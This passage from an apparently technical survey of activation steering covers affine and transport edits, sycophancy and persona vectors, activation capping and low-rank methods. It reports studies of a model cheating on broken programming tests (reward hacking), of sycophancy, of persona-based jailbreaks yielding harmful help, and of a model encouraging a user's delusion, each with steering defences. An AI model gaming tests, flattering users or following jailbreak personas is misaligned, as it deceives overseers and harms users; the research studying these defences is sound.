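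| Ordinary reflection (3) | 4.9 / 5.1 | 8.3 / 1.7 | 9.5 |
| LEACE-Switch (2) | 6.5 / 3.6 | 6.8 / 3.4 | 9.5 |
| LEACE-Switch (3) | 4.3 / 5.3 | 7.6 / 2.3 | 9.5 |
| MidSteer (1) | 9.5 / 0.4 | 0.2 / 9.7 | 9.5 |
| MidSteer (3) | 0.7 / 9.2 | 0.1 / 9.7 | 9.2 |
| MidSteer (5) | 0.1 / 9.7 | 0.1 / 9.8 | 6.3 |

Both reflections swapped dogs and cats in both directions, as the algebra predicts, but they worked better on cat prompts than on dog prompts. In Llama, they also swapped horses and motorcycles in both directions, but at strength 3 they worked better on the source prompts (about horses). With ordinary reflection, Qwen2.5-14B responded to a request for a story about a motorcycle with one about an old stallion named Max. MidSteer replaced dogs with cats and left cat prompts alone, but at high strength it also put cats into answers about wolves.

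At its exact strength, MidSteer hardly changed the language models' answers, although the same strength turned horses into motorcycles in an image model. This may be because the word "dog" in the prompt and the language models' feed-forward networks also carry information about dogs, and the edit changes neither. Marshall and colleagues avoid this problem by editing a layer's full output. The strength that is exact for the activations isn't necessarily right for the behavior, so a search over strengths is still needed.

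These experiments don't show that an affine edit is better than a constant vector, because Gaintseva and colleagues did not include adding a constant vector in the comparison. The baseline they call "vanilla steering" is the ordinary reflection.

Replacing toxicity with helpfulness worked less well than replacing animals. The table gives results at strength 5, with toxicity measured on prompts that tend to provoke toxic text.

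| Edit | Llama 2 7B: toxicity / helpfulness | Qwen2.5-14B: toxicity / helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.371 / 0.117 | 0.265 / 0.081 |
| Ordinary reflection | 0.380 / 0.029 | 0.239 / 0.031 |
| LEACE-Switch | 0.346 / 0.116 | 0.244 / 0.081 |
| MidSteer | 0.281 / 0.117 | 0.256 / 0.081 |

MidSteer clearly reduced toxicity in Llama, but in Qwen it raised toxicity at three of the five strengths tested. Helpfulness did not rise in either model, so even in Llama the edit was closer to suppressing toxicity than to replacing it with helpfulness.

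Unlike gates, these affine edits can be added without slowing the model down. An attention layer ends with a matrix multiplication, so the experimenter can merge the edit into that matrix once, before running the model. The same works for ACE only when it edits the output of a matrix multiplication, because no single weight matrix can absorb an edit to the full residual stream.

### Matching averages and spreads

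The edits so far control an average or a covariance with a label. *Representation Surgery* also matches how the activations are spread out. For a single entry with mean m and standard deviation s in the source class, and m′ and s′ in the target class, its second edit is

h′ = m′ + (s′/s)(h − m).

If supporting activations have mean 54 and standard deviation 1, and opposing activations have mean 50 and standard deviation 2, the edit turns 54 into 50 and 55 into 52. If the two standard deviations are equal, the slope is 1, so the edit only adds a constant.

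For whole activations with covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, the slope becomes the matrix

A = Σ₁^(−1/2)(Σ₁^(1/2)Σ₂Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2)Σ₁^(−1/2).

The derivation assumes that both covariance matrices have full rank. If the two classes are also Gaussian, this edit is the optimal-transport map between them, which turns the first distribution into the second with the smallest average squared movement.

The map can't reverse stances within the class it edits. Its matrix is positive definite, so it never changes the order of two activations along the line that joins them. It can still move one whole group onto another. Swapping the two groups would therefore require two maps, one for each direction, and a classifier to choose between them.

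*Representation Surgery* first tested the edits on classifiers that predict a person's profession from a biography. It measured the gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly recognized each profession. With activations from Llama 2 7B, the gap was 0.143 without an edit, 0.139 after matching means, 0.133 with LEACE and 0.085 after matching means and covariances. Accuracy stayed between 78% and 80%. In a similar test with two dialects of English, however, matching means alone reduced bias about as much as matching both means and covariances.

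The experiment on generated text used GPT-2 Large to produce 25 completions for each of 10,000 prompts. At every step, a gate applied the edit only if the activation was closer to the toxic average than to the nontoxic one.

| Method | Completions classified as toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 25% | 24.7 |
| Matching means | 16% | 28.0 |
| Matching means and covariances | 9% | 30.7 |
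| DExperts | 2% | 27.2 |

Matching covariances reduced toxicity further but made the text less fluent. DExperts, the best earlier method, produced less toxic and more fluent text than either edit, though it needs additional training. The edit acted on the last hidden state, so no later layers could turn a constant vector into a varying effect. Matching covariances may therefore help less at an earlier layer.

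### Transport one entry at a time

A full covariance matrix is hard to estimate from few examples. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) instead fits a separate map for each entry of the activation vector. The exact one-dimensional map moves each value to the value with the same rank in the target distribution, so the source's median becomes the target's median. The practical version, Linear-AcT, uses a slope and a constant. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), this method and a later one, LinEAS, average the activations over each text's tokens before fitting the maps.

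The affine version works poorly when values fall into separate clusters. Suppose the source values are −1, −1, 1 and 1, and the target values are 0, 0, 0 and 4. Matching the mean and spread turns −1 into about −0.73 and 1 into about 2.73, neither of which occurs in the target. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* reports that activation distributions mostly have a single peak, so this problem may be uncommon.

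Treating entries separately can also miss the concept entirely. If the source activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the target activations are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), each entry takes the values 1 and −1 in both classes. Each one-dimensional map therefore leaves its entry unchanged, even though the classes differ.

Clustering is another way to handle activations with several peaks. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) examines CHaRS, a method that divides both sets of activations into clusters and solves a transport problem between them. The study compares CHaRS with a difference of means at equal strength and at equal toxicity, since a method may otherwise seem better only because it steers more strongly.

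### Replacing a factual belief

*SAKE* (2025) uses a transport map to edit facts. It collects activations for prompts about the old fact and for its replacement, then fits an affine map from the first set to the second that matches their means and covariances. When a new prompt falls within the scope of the edit, SAKE replaces the last hidden state of the final token with the map's output. Like the other transport methods, it needs a way to decide which prompts are in scope.

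An online forum post describes an experiment to make Gemma 3 1B believe that the Moon is made of cheese. It fitted a matrix and a constant vector at each layer in turn, accounting for the edits at earlier layers. With little regularization (a penalty on large weights), the model contradicted itself, first saying rock and then cheese. With heavy regularization, it answered "yes" and invented a scientific-sounding history to support the claim.

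The evidence is only suggestive because the post gives a few sample answers and no success rates. It also doesn't show that the matrix was necessary. Heavy regularization shrinks the part of the edit that depends on the activation, so the constant part may have produced most of the effect. Training a constant vector on the same pairs would test this.

### Sycophancy: one vector, opposite answers

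Constant vectors can raise and lower sycophancy, even though a sycophantic model must support a policy when talking to one user and oppose it when talking to another. The edit doesn't need to depend on the model's state because the model already infers the user's opinion.

Suppose the model's final stance is 1 + kp, where 1 is its own mild support for a policy and p is +1 for a user who supports the policy and −1 for a user who opposes it. With k = 0.5, the stances are 1.5 and 0.5, so the model supports the policy with both users. With k = 2, they are 3 and −1, so it agrees with each user. A constant vector can cause this change if it increases k, for example by making later tokens attend more to the user's opinion.

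In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested whether one vector works for different kinds of sycophancy. In the conversations they used, a user makes a false claim or states an opinion, the assistant corrects the claim or stays neutral, and the user pushes back. They extracted difference-of-means vectors by comparing replies that gave in with replies that didn't.

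In Gemma 3 12B, the vectors for sycophancy about facts and about opinions were very similar (cosine similarity 0.84), and either one could move the sycophancy rate between about 63% and 82%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two vectors were almost perpendicular (−0.11), and each worked better on its own kind of sycophancy.

| Behavior in Llama 3.1 8B | Range with its own vector | Range with the other vector |
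|---|---|---|
| Giving in on facts | 22 points | 11 points |
| Giving in on opinions | 59 points | 19 points |

Combining the examples into one vector reduced Llama's sycophancy to 11% on facts and 14% on opinions while keeping most answers usable. Adding the two vectors with separately chosen strengths reduced it to 9% and 7%. The sum of two constant vectors is still constant, so this improvement requires a state-dependent edit only if facts and opinions need different strengths. In that case, a gate could choose between the two settings.

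The choice of examples matters here as well. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compared three sycophancy vectors. The most effective one, which also kept the text the most coherent, came from replies that explicitly agreed or disagreed with the user, such as by apologizing for a mistake and then giving the user's answer.

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, reduced sycophancy with vectors for general roles, such as a skeptic or a judge. They used 300 philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion, and showed each question with the two answers in both orders, which mattered because Gemma 2 27B chose option A 93% of the time. Gemma's sycophancy rate was 59.7% before steering. Adding the skeptic vector lowered it by 9.6 percentage points, and adding a vector extracted from sycophantic and honest answers lowered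 it by 8.9 points.

The effect in Qwen3 32B is harder to interpret because random vectors of the same length also reduced sycophancy. With either the skeptic or the judge vector, Qwen still gave the correct fact in response to all eight true claims and all eight false ones, so the vectors did not simply make it disagree with everything. Vectors for agreeable roles, such as a peacekeeper, did not reliably increase sycophancy, so reversing the meaning of a role doesn't necessarily reverse its effect.

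A vector can amplify a user's view only if the model has inferred that view. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) varied separately whether the prompt stated the user's political opinion and whether it gave the user's identity. Some of the 13 models responded more to opinions and others more to identities. A vector extracted from prompts with stated opinions may therefore do little when the prompt gives only the user's identity, so a test should include both kinds of prompt.

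A test for sycophancy should also include the same question from users with opposite views. A vector that increases sycophancy moves the two answers apart, while one that only pushes the model toward a particular position moves both in the same direction.

### Political and moral stances

Most published experiments on political stances test the first of the three requests, a push in one direction. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), which covered seven models and 14 languages, shifted models toward a chosen ideology by steering the outputs of selected attention heads. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) built one vector per layer for each ideological axis in two 7-billion-parameter models, using the weights of a classifier that separates left-leaning from right-leaning prompts.

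Neither work shows whether exchanging stances needs an affine edit. A search found no direct comparison of constant vectors and affine edits for reversing political or moral stances, but it was limited, especially for moral stances. The dog and cat experiments are the closest evidence, but they lack a constant-vector baseline.

A constant vector may have an advantage in politics that the animal experiments don't capture. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* found that larger models leaned more clearly toward libertarian-left positions. Suppose a model supports a carbon tax and opposes a tax cut for high earners. The scores below use positive numbers for support and for right-leaning positions.

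| Policy | Support, before → after | Left–right position, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | +2 → −2 | −2 → +2 |
| Tax cut for high earners | −2 → +2 | −2 → +2 |

This is an exchange when measured by support, so it requires a reflection. On an ideological scale, both answers move by +4, which a constant offset can do. If the later layers turn an ideological position into a stance on each policy, a vector along the left–right direction could reverse both answers. This won't work for a model with mixed views, because the same vector would push its right-leaning answers further right.

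A useful experiment would therefore use equal numbers of supported and opposed policies from each side of politics. It would train a constant vector, a reflection around the midpoint and a small LoRA on the same reversed answers, then test them on new policies. It would need to report results separately for each of the four groups, because an edit that makes the model oppose everything would reverse half of the answers and look partly successful on average. Prompting the model to argue against its usual view would show whether the frozen model can already perform the reversal.

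## Changing a persona and holding it through a conversation

A persona is a consistent way of speaking and behaving, such as that of a pirate, a skeptic or the helpful assistant that most chat models play by default. An edit to a persona has to work on every topic and keep working as the conversation gets longer. Changing a persona can mean any of four tasks, and researchers have tested some much more than others.

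| Task | Example | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Install one trait everywhere | Make every answer more outgoing | Constant vectors, in many experiments |
| Replace one persona with another | Turn a prompted villain back into the assistant | Constant vectors and caps, mostly from or to the default persona |
| Switch persona on a cue | Become a patient tutor when the user is a child | Strengths predicted at each turn, for changes of mood |
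| Keep the normal persona | Stay level-headed with a distressed user | Caps, and reminders in the prompt |

### Installing one trait

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) automated the extraction of a constant vector for a trait. The method needs only a plain-language description of the trait (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The vector is again the difference between mean activations on contrasting prompts. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) follows the same steps. A language model writes the prompts, 40 questions and a grading rubric. Half of the questions are used to extract the vector and the other half to test it.

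Feng and colleagues extracted ten such vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality dimensions. The table gives GPT-4.1-mini's scores for five of the traits, from 0 to 100, at four steering strengths.

| Trait | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
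| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The model was already so dependable that steering could not raise the score further. Self-interest hardly rose either, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. A poor vector could also explain why self-interest rose so little. The method averages activations over finished answers, and Ye and colleagues found that such averages steer much less well than activations from just before the answer.

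Filtering the vector helps. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (CCS) takes the difference between one trait's average activation and the average over all the traits, then keeps only the part along directions in which the target trait's activations vary more than those of the other traits. On Big Five traits, CCS scored 82 to 86 on three models, compared with 75 to 77 for a plain difference of means and 70 to 86 for prompting. These scores come from settings that kept the answers fluent and relevant.

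Trained constant vectors also do well. On three other persona traits, Heyman and Vandeputte found that constant vectors at every layer performed almost the same as computed strengths. Gröger and colleagues' shift adapters did about as well as LoRA on most of the traits they tested. A constant vector is therefore usually enough for a trait that should appear in every answer.

Fine-tuning sometimes teaches a model an unwanted trait along with the intended skill. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues proposed adding a constant vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. Suppose the training answers are most likely when the activation's component along a sycophancy vector is 5, and the model starts at 2. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to raise the component by 3. If the experimenter adds the 3 during training, gradient descent has little left to correct,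 and the component stays near 2 after the vector is removed.

### Replacing one persona with another

At the edited layer, a constant vector is enough to replace a persona only if every conversation starts from the same persona. A vector that moves a pirate persona's average activation onto a tutor's also shifts the default assistant, just as the vector that turned dogs into cats shifted unrelated prompts.

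In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. In all three models, the main direction of variation ran from fantastical characters to roles that resemble the default assistant. The paper defines the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average over the roles.

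Steering away from the Assistant end removes the default persona without determining what replaces it. Qwen tended to invent a human biography, while Gemma more often adopted nonhuman characters. At high steering strengths, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical prose.

A vector for one role is more specific. Kelkar and colleagues took skeptic, judge and devil's advocate vectors from Lu and colleagues' library. On average, these reduced the log-odds of a sycophantic answer 68% as much as a vector extracted from examples of sycophancy did in Gemma, and 98% as much in Qwen. The scientist and contrarian vectors also reduced sycophancy in both models, but they had to be added in Gemma and subtracted in Qwen.

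Researchers have also used steering to return a model from a prompted character to the assistant. A persona-based jailbreak asks the model to play someone who would help with a harmful request. In Lu and colleagues' tests, these prompts produced harmful answers 65 to 89% of the time, and adding a constant vector toward the Assistant end lowered the rate. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, tried a similar jailbreak on Qwen3-32B in nine languages. Without steering, 51% of answers gave clear, useful help with the harmful request, and constant steering reduced this to 23%.

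A constant vector can undo much of the harm from a prompted character without necessarily removing the character, since a model can keep playing a criminal while declining to give criminal advice. A constant vector is most likely to have trouble replacing one non-default persona with another from several different starting points, but a search found no experiment that tries this.

### Switching persona on a cue

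Feng and colleagues ran the closest test of switching. Before each reply, the model reads a description of its character and the latest situation, then chooses a strength between −2 and 2 for each personality dimension. The method drops strengths from −0.5 to 0.5, multiplies the remaining trait vectors by their strengths and adds the sum during the reply. In one example, the model plays a food truck owner who receives a friendly invitation while facing a long line of customers. The unsteered model answers politely and at length, while the steered one sounds harried.

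Feng and colleagues tested this on 100 dialogues of eight scenes each and report win rates of up to 91%. This shows that choosing a new strength at each turn can work, but the win rates don't show that it is necessary. The model has already recognized the right mood in the first step, so the experimenter could put that mood in the prompt instead. The dialogues also keep the same character throughout and change only the mood.

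A constant vector might be able to switch a persona fully when a condition is met. In earlier experiments, a single trained vector produced risky choices only after a trigger, and another steered a model toward French when the prompt contained a female name. An assistant that becomes a tutor when the user mentions being a child would likewise change its behavior in response to a cue. No direct test of such a persona switch turned up, so it remains unclear whether it needs a gate or whether a constant vector is enough.

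### How the default persona drifts

Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another language model playing the user. They measured how far each answer's average activation lay along the Assistant Axis. Coding and writing conversations mostly stayed near the default, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved well away from it.

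The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the position of the model's next answer, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous answer. The position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on a slow build-up over the conversation. One example conversation became less harmful by itself after the user switched to practical questions.

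Distance from the Assistant is a warning sign, but it doesn't measure harm directly. Its correlation with harmful answers on the next turn was between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

Long coding sessions can change a persona too. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied a real session of 1,242 user turns at up to 12 points and asked each copy an unrelated personal question, so the questions could not disturb the session. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like the answers were, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 lower after the real session than after meaningless filler of the same length. For example, a model that normally denies having preferences might name Python as its favorite programming language. The change often appeared at the first point they measured and then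 persisted.

This problem is milder than encouraging a user's delusions. Inserting one short exchange that reminded the model of its role and showed it the expected style restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested. Based on control exchanges, much of the benefit seemed to come from the interruption itself. In an appendix experiment, constant steering along the Assistant Axis restored the activation's position on the axis but not the behavior.

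Reminders can also be given only when the model drifts. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) inserted a reminder either on a fixed schedule or when measured drift crossed a threshold. Repeating the full persona or asking the model to reflect slowed the decline by 22 to 38%. A specific instruction about the drifting behavior, given only after the threshold was crossed, slowed the decline by 87%. Any activation edit meant to prevent drift should have to outperform this kind of reminder.

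### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues' own remedy is activation capping. Let v be the Assistant Axis rescaled to length one, and let τ be a threshold. The edit is

h + max(τ − v·h, 0)v.

If the component along v is at least τ, nothing changes. If it is lower, the edit raises it to exactly τ. (Despite the name, this is a minimum. Reversing v turns it into a maximum.)

Suppose a coding answer has a component of 6 along v and a reply to a distressed user has a component of 1. Adding a constant 3 gives 9 and 4, while a cap with τ = 4 gives 6 and 4. Both edits raise the reply to 4, but only the cap leaves the coding answer unchanged. The cap has the same form as Heyman and Vandeputte's computed strength, except that v is both the readout and the steering direction, so there is no readout to train.

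To set τ, Lu and colleagues recorded projections from 912,000 answers, given either as the default assistant or in a role. Of the four percentiles they tried, the 25th worked best. It is close to the average for ordinary assistant answers, so the cap probably also makes small changes to many normal activations. They applied the cap at every token in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% across 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The result may be slightly overstated, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold using these same tests.

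There is less evidence on drift itself. Lu and colleagues replayed a few conversations that had gone badly, using the same user messages with the cap on. In one, a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. The uncapped model told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality", while the capped one hedged and encouraged healthier behavior. A real user might have replied differently to the capped answers, and a few chosen examples can't show how often the cap works.

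### Capping against adding a constant

Lu and colleagues report constant steering and capping in separate experiments. The most direct comparison of the two concerns a different behavior, reward hacking. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with broken tests that the model could pass only by cheating. They extracted one direction from examples of cheating and honest reasoning, and trained others by gradient descent. Each row of the table covers 60 attempts at the broken tasks and 60 at the original ones, some with as many as 120 turns.

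| Intervention | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved the original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Extracted direction, cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Extracted direction, constant −6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Trained direction, cap at −12 | 0% | 75% | 65% |
| Trained direction, constant 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Written rules in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |

Constant addition did at least as well as capping, and the trained constant vector had the best overall result. With 60 attempts per row, differences of around ten points could easily be due to chance. Setting a minimum on a different direction, extracted from reasoning that cited the written rules, did worse than adding that direction. At the strongest settings tested, the model still cheated 10% of the time with the minimum and 3% with addition.

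Meek and colleagues still prefer caps in principle because caps change fewer activations, by smaller amounts, and keep them within a known range. These are good reasons to expect fewer side effects, but the solve rates don't show an advantage. Prompting also nearly eliminated cheating, but adding one sentence that told the model to ignore such rules undid most of the benefit. Meek and colleagues did not test the steered models with that sentence, so it is unclear whether steering would have held up better.

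How selectively a cap acts depends on its threshold, τ. Yoo and colleagues measured Qwen's default persona in 31 languages and found that only English lay above the threshold set on English data. An English cap would therefore change the model's ordinary answers in the other 30 languages, especially those with little text online. They measured activations, not capped answers, so the practical damage is unknown. Still, anyone who caps a multilingual model should set τ separately for each language.

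The direction of the axis also varied by language, with cosine similarities to the English axis ranging from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. But steering away from the Assistant along a language's own axis raised the rate of harmful help by only 2.1 points more than steering along the English axis did.

Capping has shown promising results in keeping a model in its normal persona, both against jailbreaks and in a few drifting conversations. It is still unknown whether capping works better than a well-trained constant vector.

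### Steered activations in the key-value cache

A constant vector that works on the first answer may be too strong by the tenth. Chat systems save each token's keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for later tokens. *FlowKV* (2025) describes how this cache grows with every turn. If the experimenter steers the answers, the cache accumulates keys and values computed from steered activations.

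The effect on one attention head is easy to calculate. Suppose the edit adds v to the model's answers but not to the user's messages, and let V be the head's value matrix. With attention weights aⱼ, and ignoring normalization, the head retrieves

Σ aⱼVhⱼ + pVv,

where p is the share of attention that goes to steered tokens. Early in the first answer, p might be 0.1. After several turns, when the model's own answers make up much of the context, it might be 0.6. The head then retrieves six times as much of the steering vector, on top of the v that the current token receives directly.

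This term has a limit because p can't exceed 1, but steering also changes the cached keys. The extra score from the steered keys cancels only when every token receives v. When only the answers receive it, the extra score can pull attention toward the model's earlier answers, which could encourage repetition, or push attention away from them. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) adds that ordinary steering can compound through later layers as well as later tokens. It instead edits the cached keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt.

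*Improving Activation Steering*, the project page for *Prompt–Activation Duality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), calls the problem "KV-cache contamination". In Qwen2.5-7B, steered personas that looked good on a single turn became less coherent as the conversation continued, while prompted personas stayed stable, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. But the steered model's odd sentences also stay in its context, which could have a similar effect. Recomputing the cache for earlier answers without the vector before each new turn, while leaving the text unchanged, could separate the two effects.

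The remedy, GCAD, measures what a system prompt adds to the output of the attention layers and adds that signal there, with a gate for each token. Average coherence drift improved from −18.6 to −1.9, and trait expression at the tenth turn rose from 78.0% to 93.1%. GCAD changes the signal, the place of the edit and the gating at once, so these figures don't show that the gate is necessary.

A good enough fixed direction can last through a long conversation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* ran 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B on five concepts, keeping the cache between turns. The table gives the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept.

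| Method | First turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 36% | 10% |
| Linear-AcT | 52% | 37% |
| CCS | 93% | 80% |
| System prompt | 91% | 71% |

The plain difference of means produced repetitive text, while CCS ended ahead of the system prompt. CCS scales its strength to the length of each activation, so it isn't strictly a constant offset, but it has no gate and always uses the same direction. It probably succeeded because its vector carries less irrelevant material into each turn. When the researchers took about 90% of their examples from one group of topics, the score of an uncleaned vector fell by 46%, and that of CCS by 12%. The concepts tested were topics rather than personas, so the comparison with GCAD is indirect.

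Steering fewer tokens should also leave less of the vector in the cache. *One Token Can Be Enough* found that short interventions, sometimes at a single token, often preserved more general ability for the same control. The opposite risk is that the effect fades. In *Model vs. User* (2026), the assistant expressed one value while the user pushed toward an opposing one. Qwen's score for the assistant's value fell from 2.10 on the first turn to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second, while Llama 8B's stayed between 0.55 and 0.83 throughout. Anyone choosing a steering strength for a chatbot should therefore test it over whole conversations, including some where the user resists the persona.

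## Using low-rank and learned maps

Most of the edits so far move an activation along directions the experimenter fixed in advance, even when they vary how far it moves. Low-rank and learned maps can also change the direction from one input to the next. They have produced some of the best published steering scores. However, few of the experiments compare these maps with a constant vector trained on the same data, which would show whether the changing direction was responsible for the scores.

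### When the direction should change

*Learning to Steer* (Parekh, Khayatan et al., 2025) gives an example. A safe model should decline when a user asks for help with a crime, but recommend a professional when the user asks for financial advice. If the frozen model already represents which response suits which request, one vector that makes it more cautious may produce both. If not, the two kinds of request may need different vectors, such as (3, 0) and (0, 3). The average, (1.5, 1.5), gives each kind half of the change it needs, plus an equal amount of a change it doesn't need.

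A steering direction that varies with the input is worth trying when the best trained constant vector fails on new inputs and vectors fitted to one group of inputs don't work on another.

A learned map has three drawbacks. It needs examples from every group, while a constant vector can pool all the examples to estimate one set of numbers. A flexible map can also overfit, which probably happened when a small neural network replaced AlphaSteer's linear fit and the model stopped answering many harmless questions. Finally, a map is harder to inspect because what it adds may change with each prompt. A constant vector adds the same thing to every input, so an experimenter only needs to compare it with other known vectors once.

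### LoReFT term by term

LoReFT, from *ReFT*, replaces an activation h with

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

R is a matrix whose r rows have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so Rh gives the activation's current coordinates along r directions. Wh + b gives the coordinates it should have instead, where W is another matrix with r rows and b is a list of r numbers. The difference, Wh + b − Rh, is the correction for each coordinate, and Rᵀ turns the r corrections into a change to the whole activation. The edit sets the coordinates along the r directions to exactly Wh + b and leaves everything perpendicular to those directions unchanged.

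For example, let d = 2, r = 1, R = (1, 0), W = (0, 0.5) and b = 1. The activation (3, 4) has a current coordinate of 3 and a target of 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3, so nothing changes. The activation (3, 0) has a target of 1, so it becomes (1, 0).

Several simpler edits are special cases.

| Choice of W | Effect on the coordinates |
|---|---|
| W = R | Adds b to them, which is a constant offset |
| W = 0 | Sets them to b |
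| W = −R | Reflects them around b/2 |

At rank 1, with u as the single direction, LoReFT's formula becomes h + ((w − u)·h + b)u. This has the same form as CLAS, except that training also chooses the direction. The change is always a multiple of u, so only its size and sign can vary between activations. From rank 2 upward, its direction can vary too. For example, rank-2 LoReFT can add (3, 0) to one activation and (0, 3) to another.

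A simpler variant, DiReFT, drops the subtraction and the requirement that the directions be perpendicular:

h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b).

This is the general low-rank update, which amounts to applying LoRA directly to the activation. It trains faster than LoReFT and did only slightly worse on commonsense reasoning.

Both methods freeze the model and use gradient descent to make the desired answers more likely. They edit only a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, so the extra computation doesn't grow with the length of the prompt or the answer. On commonsense reasoning, LoReFT did better than LoRA with far fewer trained parameters. But LoReFT was mainly compared with other kinds of fine-tuning, which doesn't show that its tasks need a changing direction. Gröger and colleagues' constant shift adapters also matched LoRA on many tasks.

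Raising the rank does not reliably fix an edit that works poorly. Hsu and colleagues compared ranks 1, 4 and 8 in the CLAS paper and found that a higher rank did not consistently help. At width 4,096, going from rank 1 to rank 8 raises the number of LoReFT parameters per layer from 8,193 to 65,544. With only a few training answers, many settings of these parameters fit the answers equally well, and some will work badly on new prompts.

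### AxBench and its 2025 ranking

In AxBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, a model must work a concept into its answers to unrelated instructions, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge while explaining how to sort a list. The benchmark has 500 concepts for each of four settings (two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two of Gemma 2 9B). Each concept has 144 training examples, half of them answers that contain the concept.

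To test a vector, Wu and colleagues generated answers to ten new instructions at 14 strengths. They used half of the instructions to choose a strength and the other half to score the vector at that strength. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expressed the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which heavily penalizes a weakness in any of them. For example, ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0.

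| Method | Average score | Kind of edit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | None |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | Low-rank, four layers |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | 0.676 | Weights |
| LoRA | 0.615 | Weights, low-rank |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | Constant offset, one layer |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | Constant offset, one layer |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | Constant offset, one layer |

Despite its name, ReFT-r1 adds a constant vector, αw, at test time, as difference-of-means steering does. The strength of the edit depends on the activations only during training, when the code scores each token by relu(w·h), averages the k highest scores in the text, and adds w times that average. This trains w to both detect and produce the concept. The rise from 0.239 to 0.543 therefore comes from a better vector, not from a state-dependent edit.

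Good detection again didn't guarantee good steering. The weights of a linear classifier detected concepts about as accurately as a difference of means did, but scored only 0.098 for steering.

The last row of the table is weaker evidence for LoReFT than it looks. The supervised steering vector, a constant vector trained on the same concepts, almost always failed, but later experiments showed that the training procedure caused the failures.

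### Better training for constant vectors

Wu and colleagues had trained this vector at a fixed strength of one and searched for a better strength afterwards. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, instead drew a random strength at each training step. With this change and a new search over training settings, the score at layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B rose from 0.072 to 0.663. The vector's form did not change, and the training objective was still to make the wanted answers more likely.

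They then introduced an objective called Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). Each training instruction has one answer with the concept and one without. When the code adds the vector, training raises the probability of the answer with the concept relative to the other. The answer with the concept gets more weight if the unedited model assigns it a low probability. RePS also trains the reverse case, where the code removes any positive component of the activation along the vector and training favors the answer without the concept.

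The next table compares three kinds of edit, each trained with RePS on the same examples and with the same number of search runs. Scores for the Gemma 2 models are averages over two layers.

| Edit | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant vector | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| LoReFT, rank 4 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
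| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.55 |

Here the constant vector was trained on the same data as the low-rank edits. The low-rank edits did better on the smallest model, results were mixed on the next smallest, and the constant vector did much better on the two largest.

LoReFT includes constant offsets as a special case, so it must have failed on the 27-billion-parameter model for a reason other than the form of its edit, such as poor training settings or its restriction to prompt tokens. Wu, Yu and colleagues note that a longer search might improve both low-rank methods. In practice, a more flexible edit can be much harder to train well than a constant vector.

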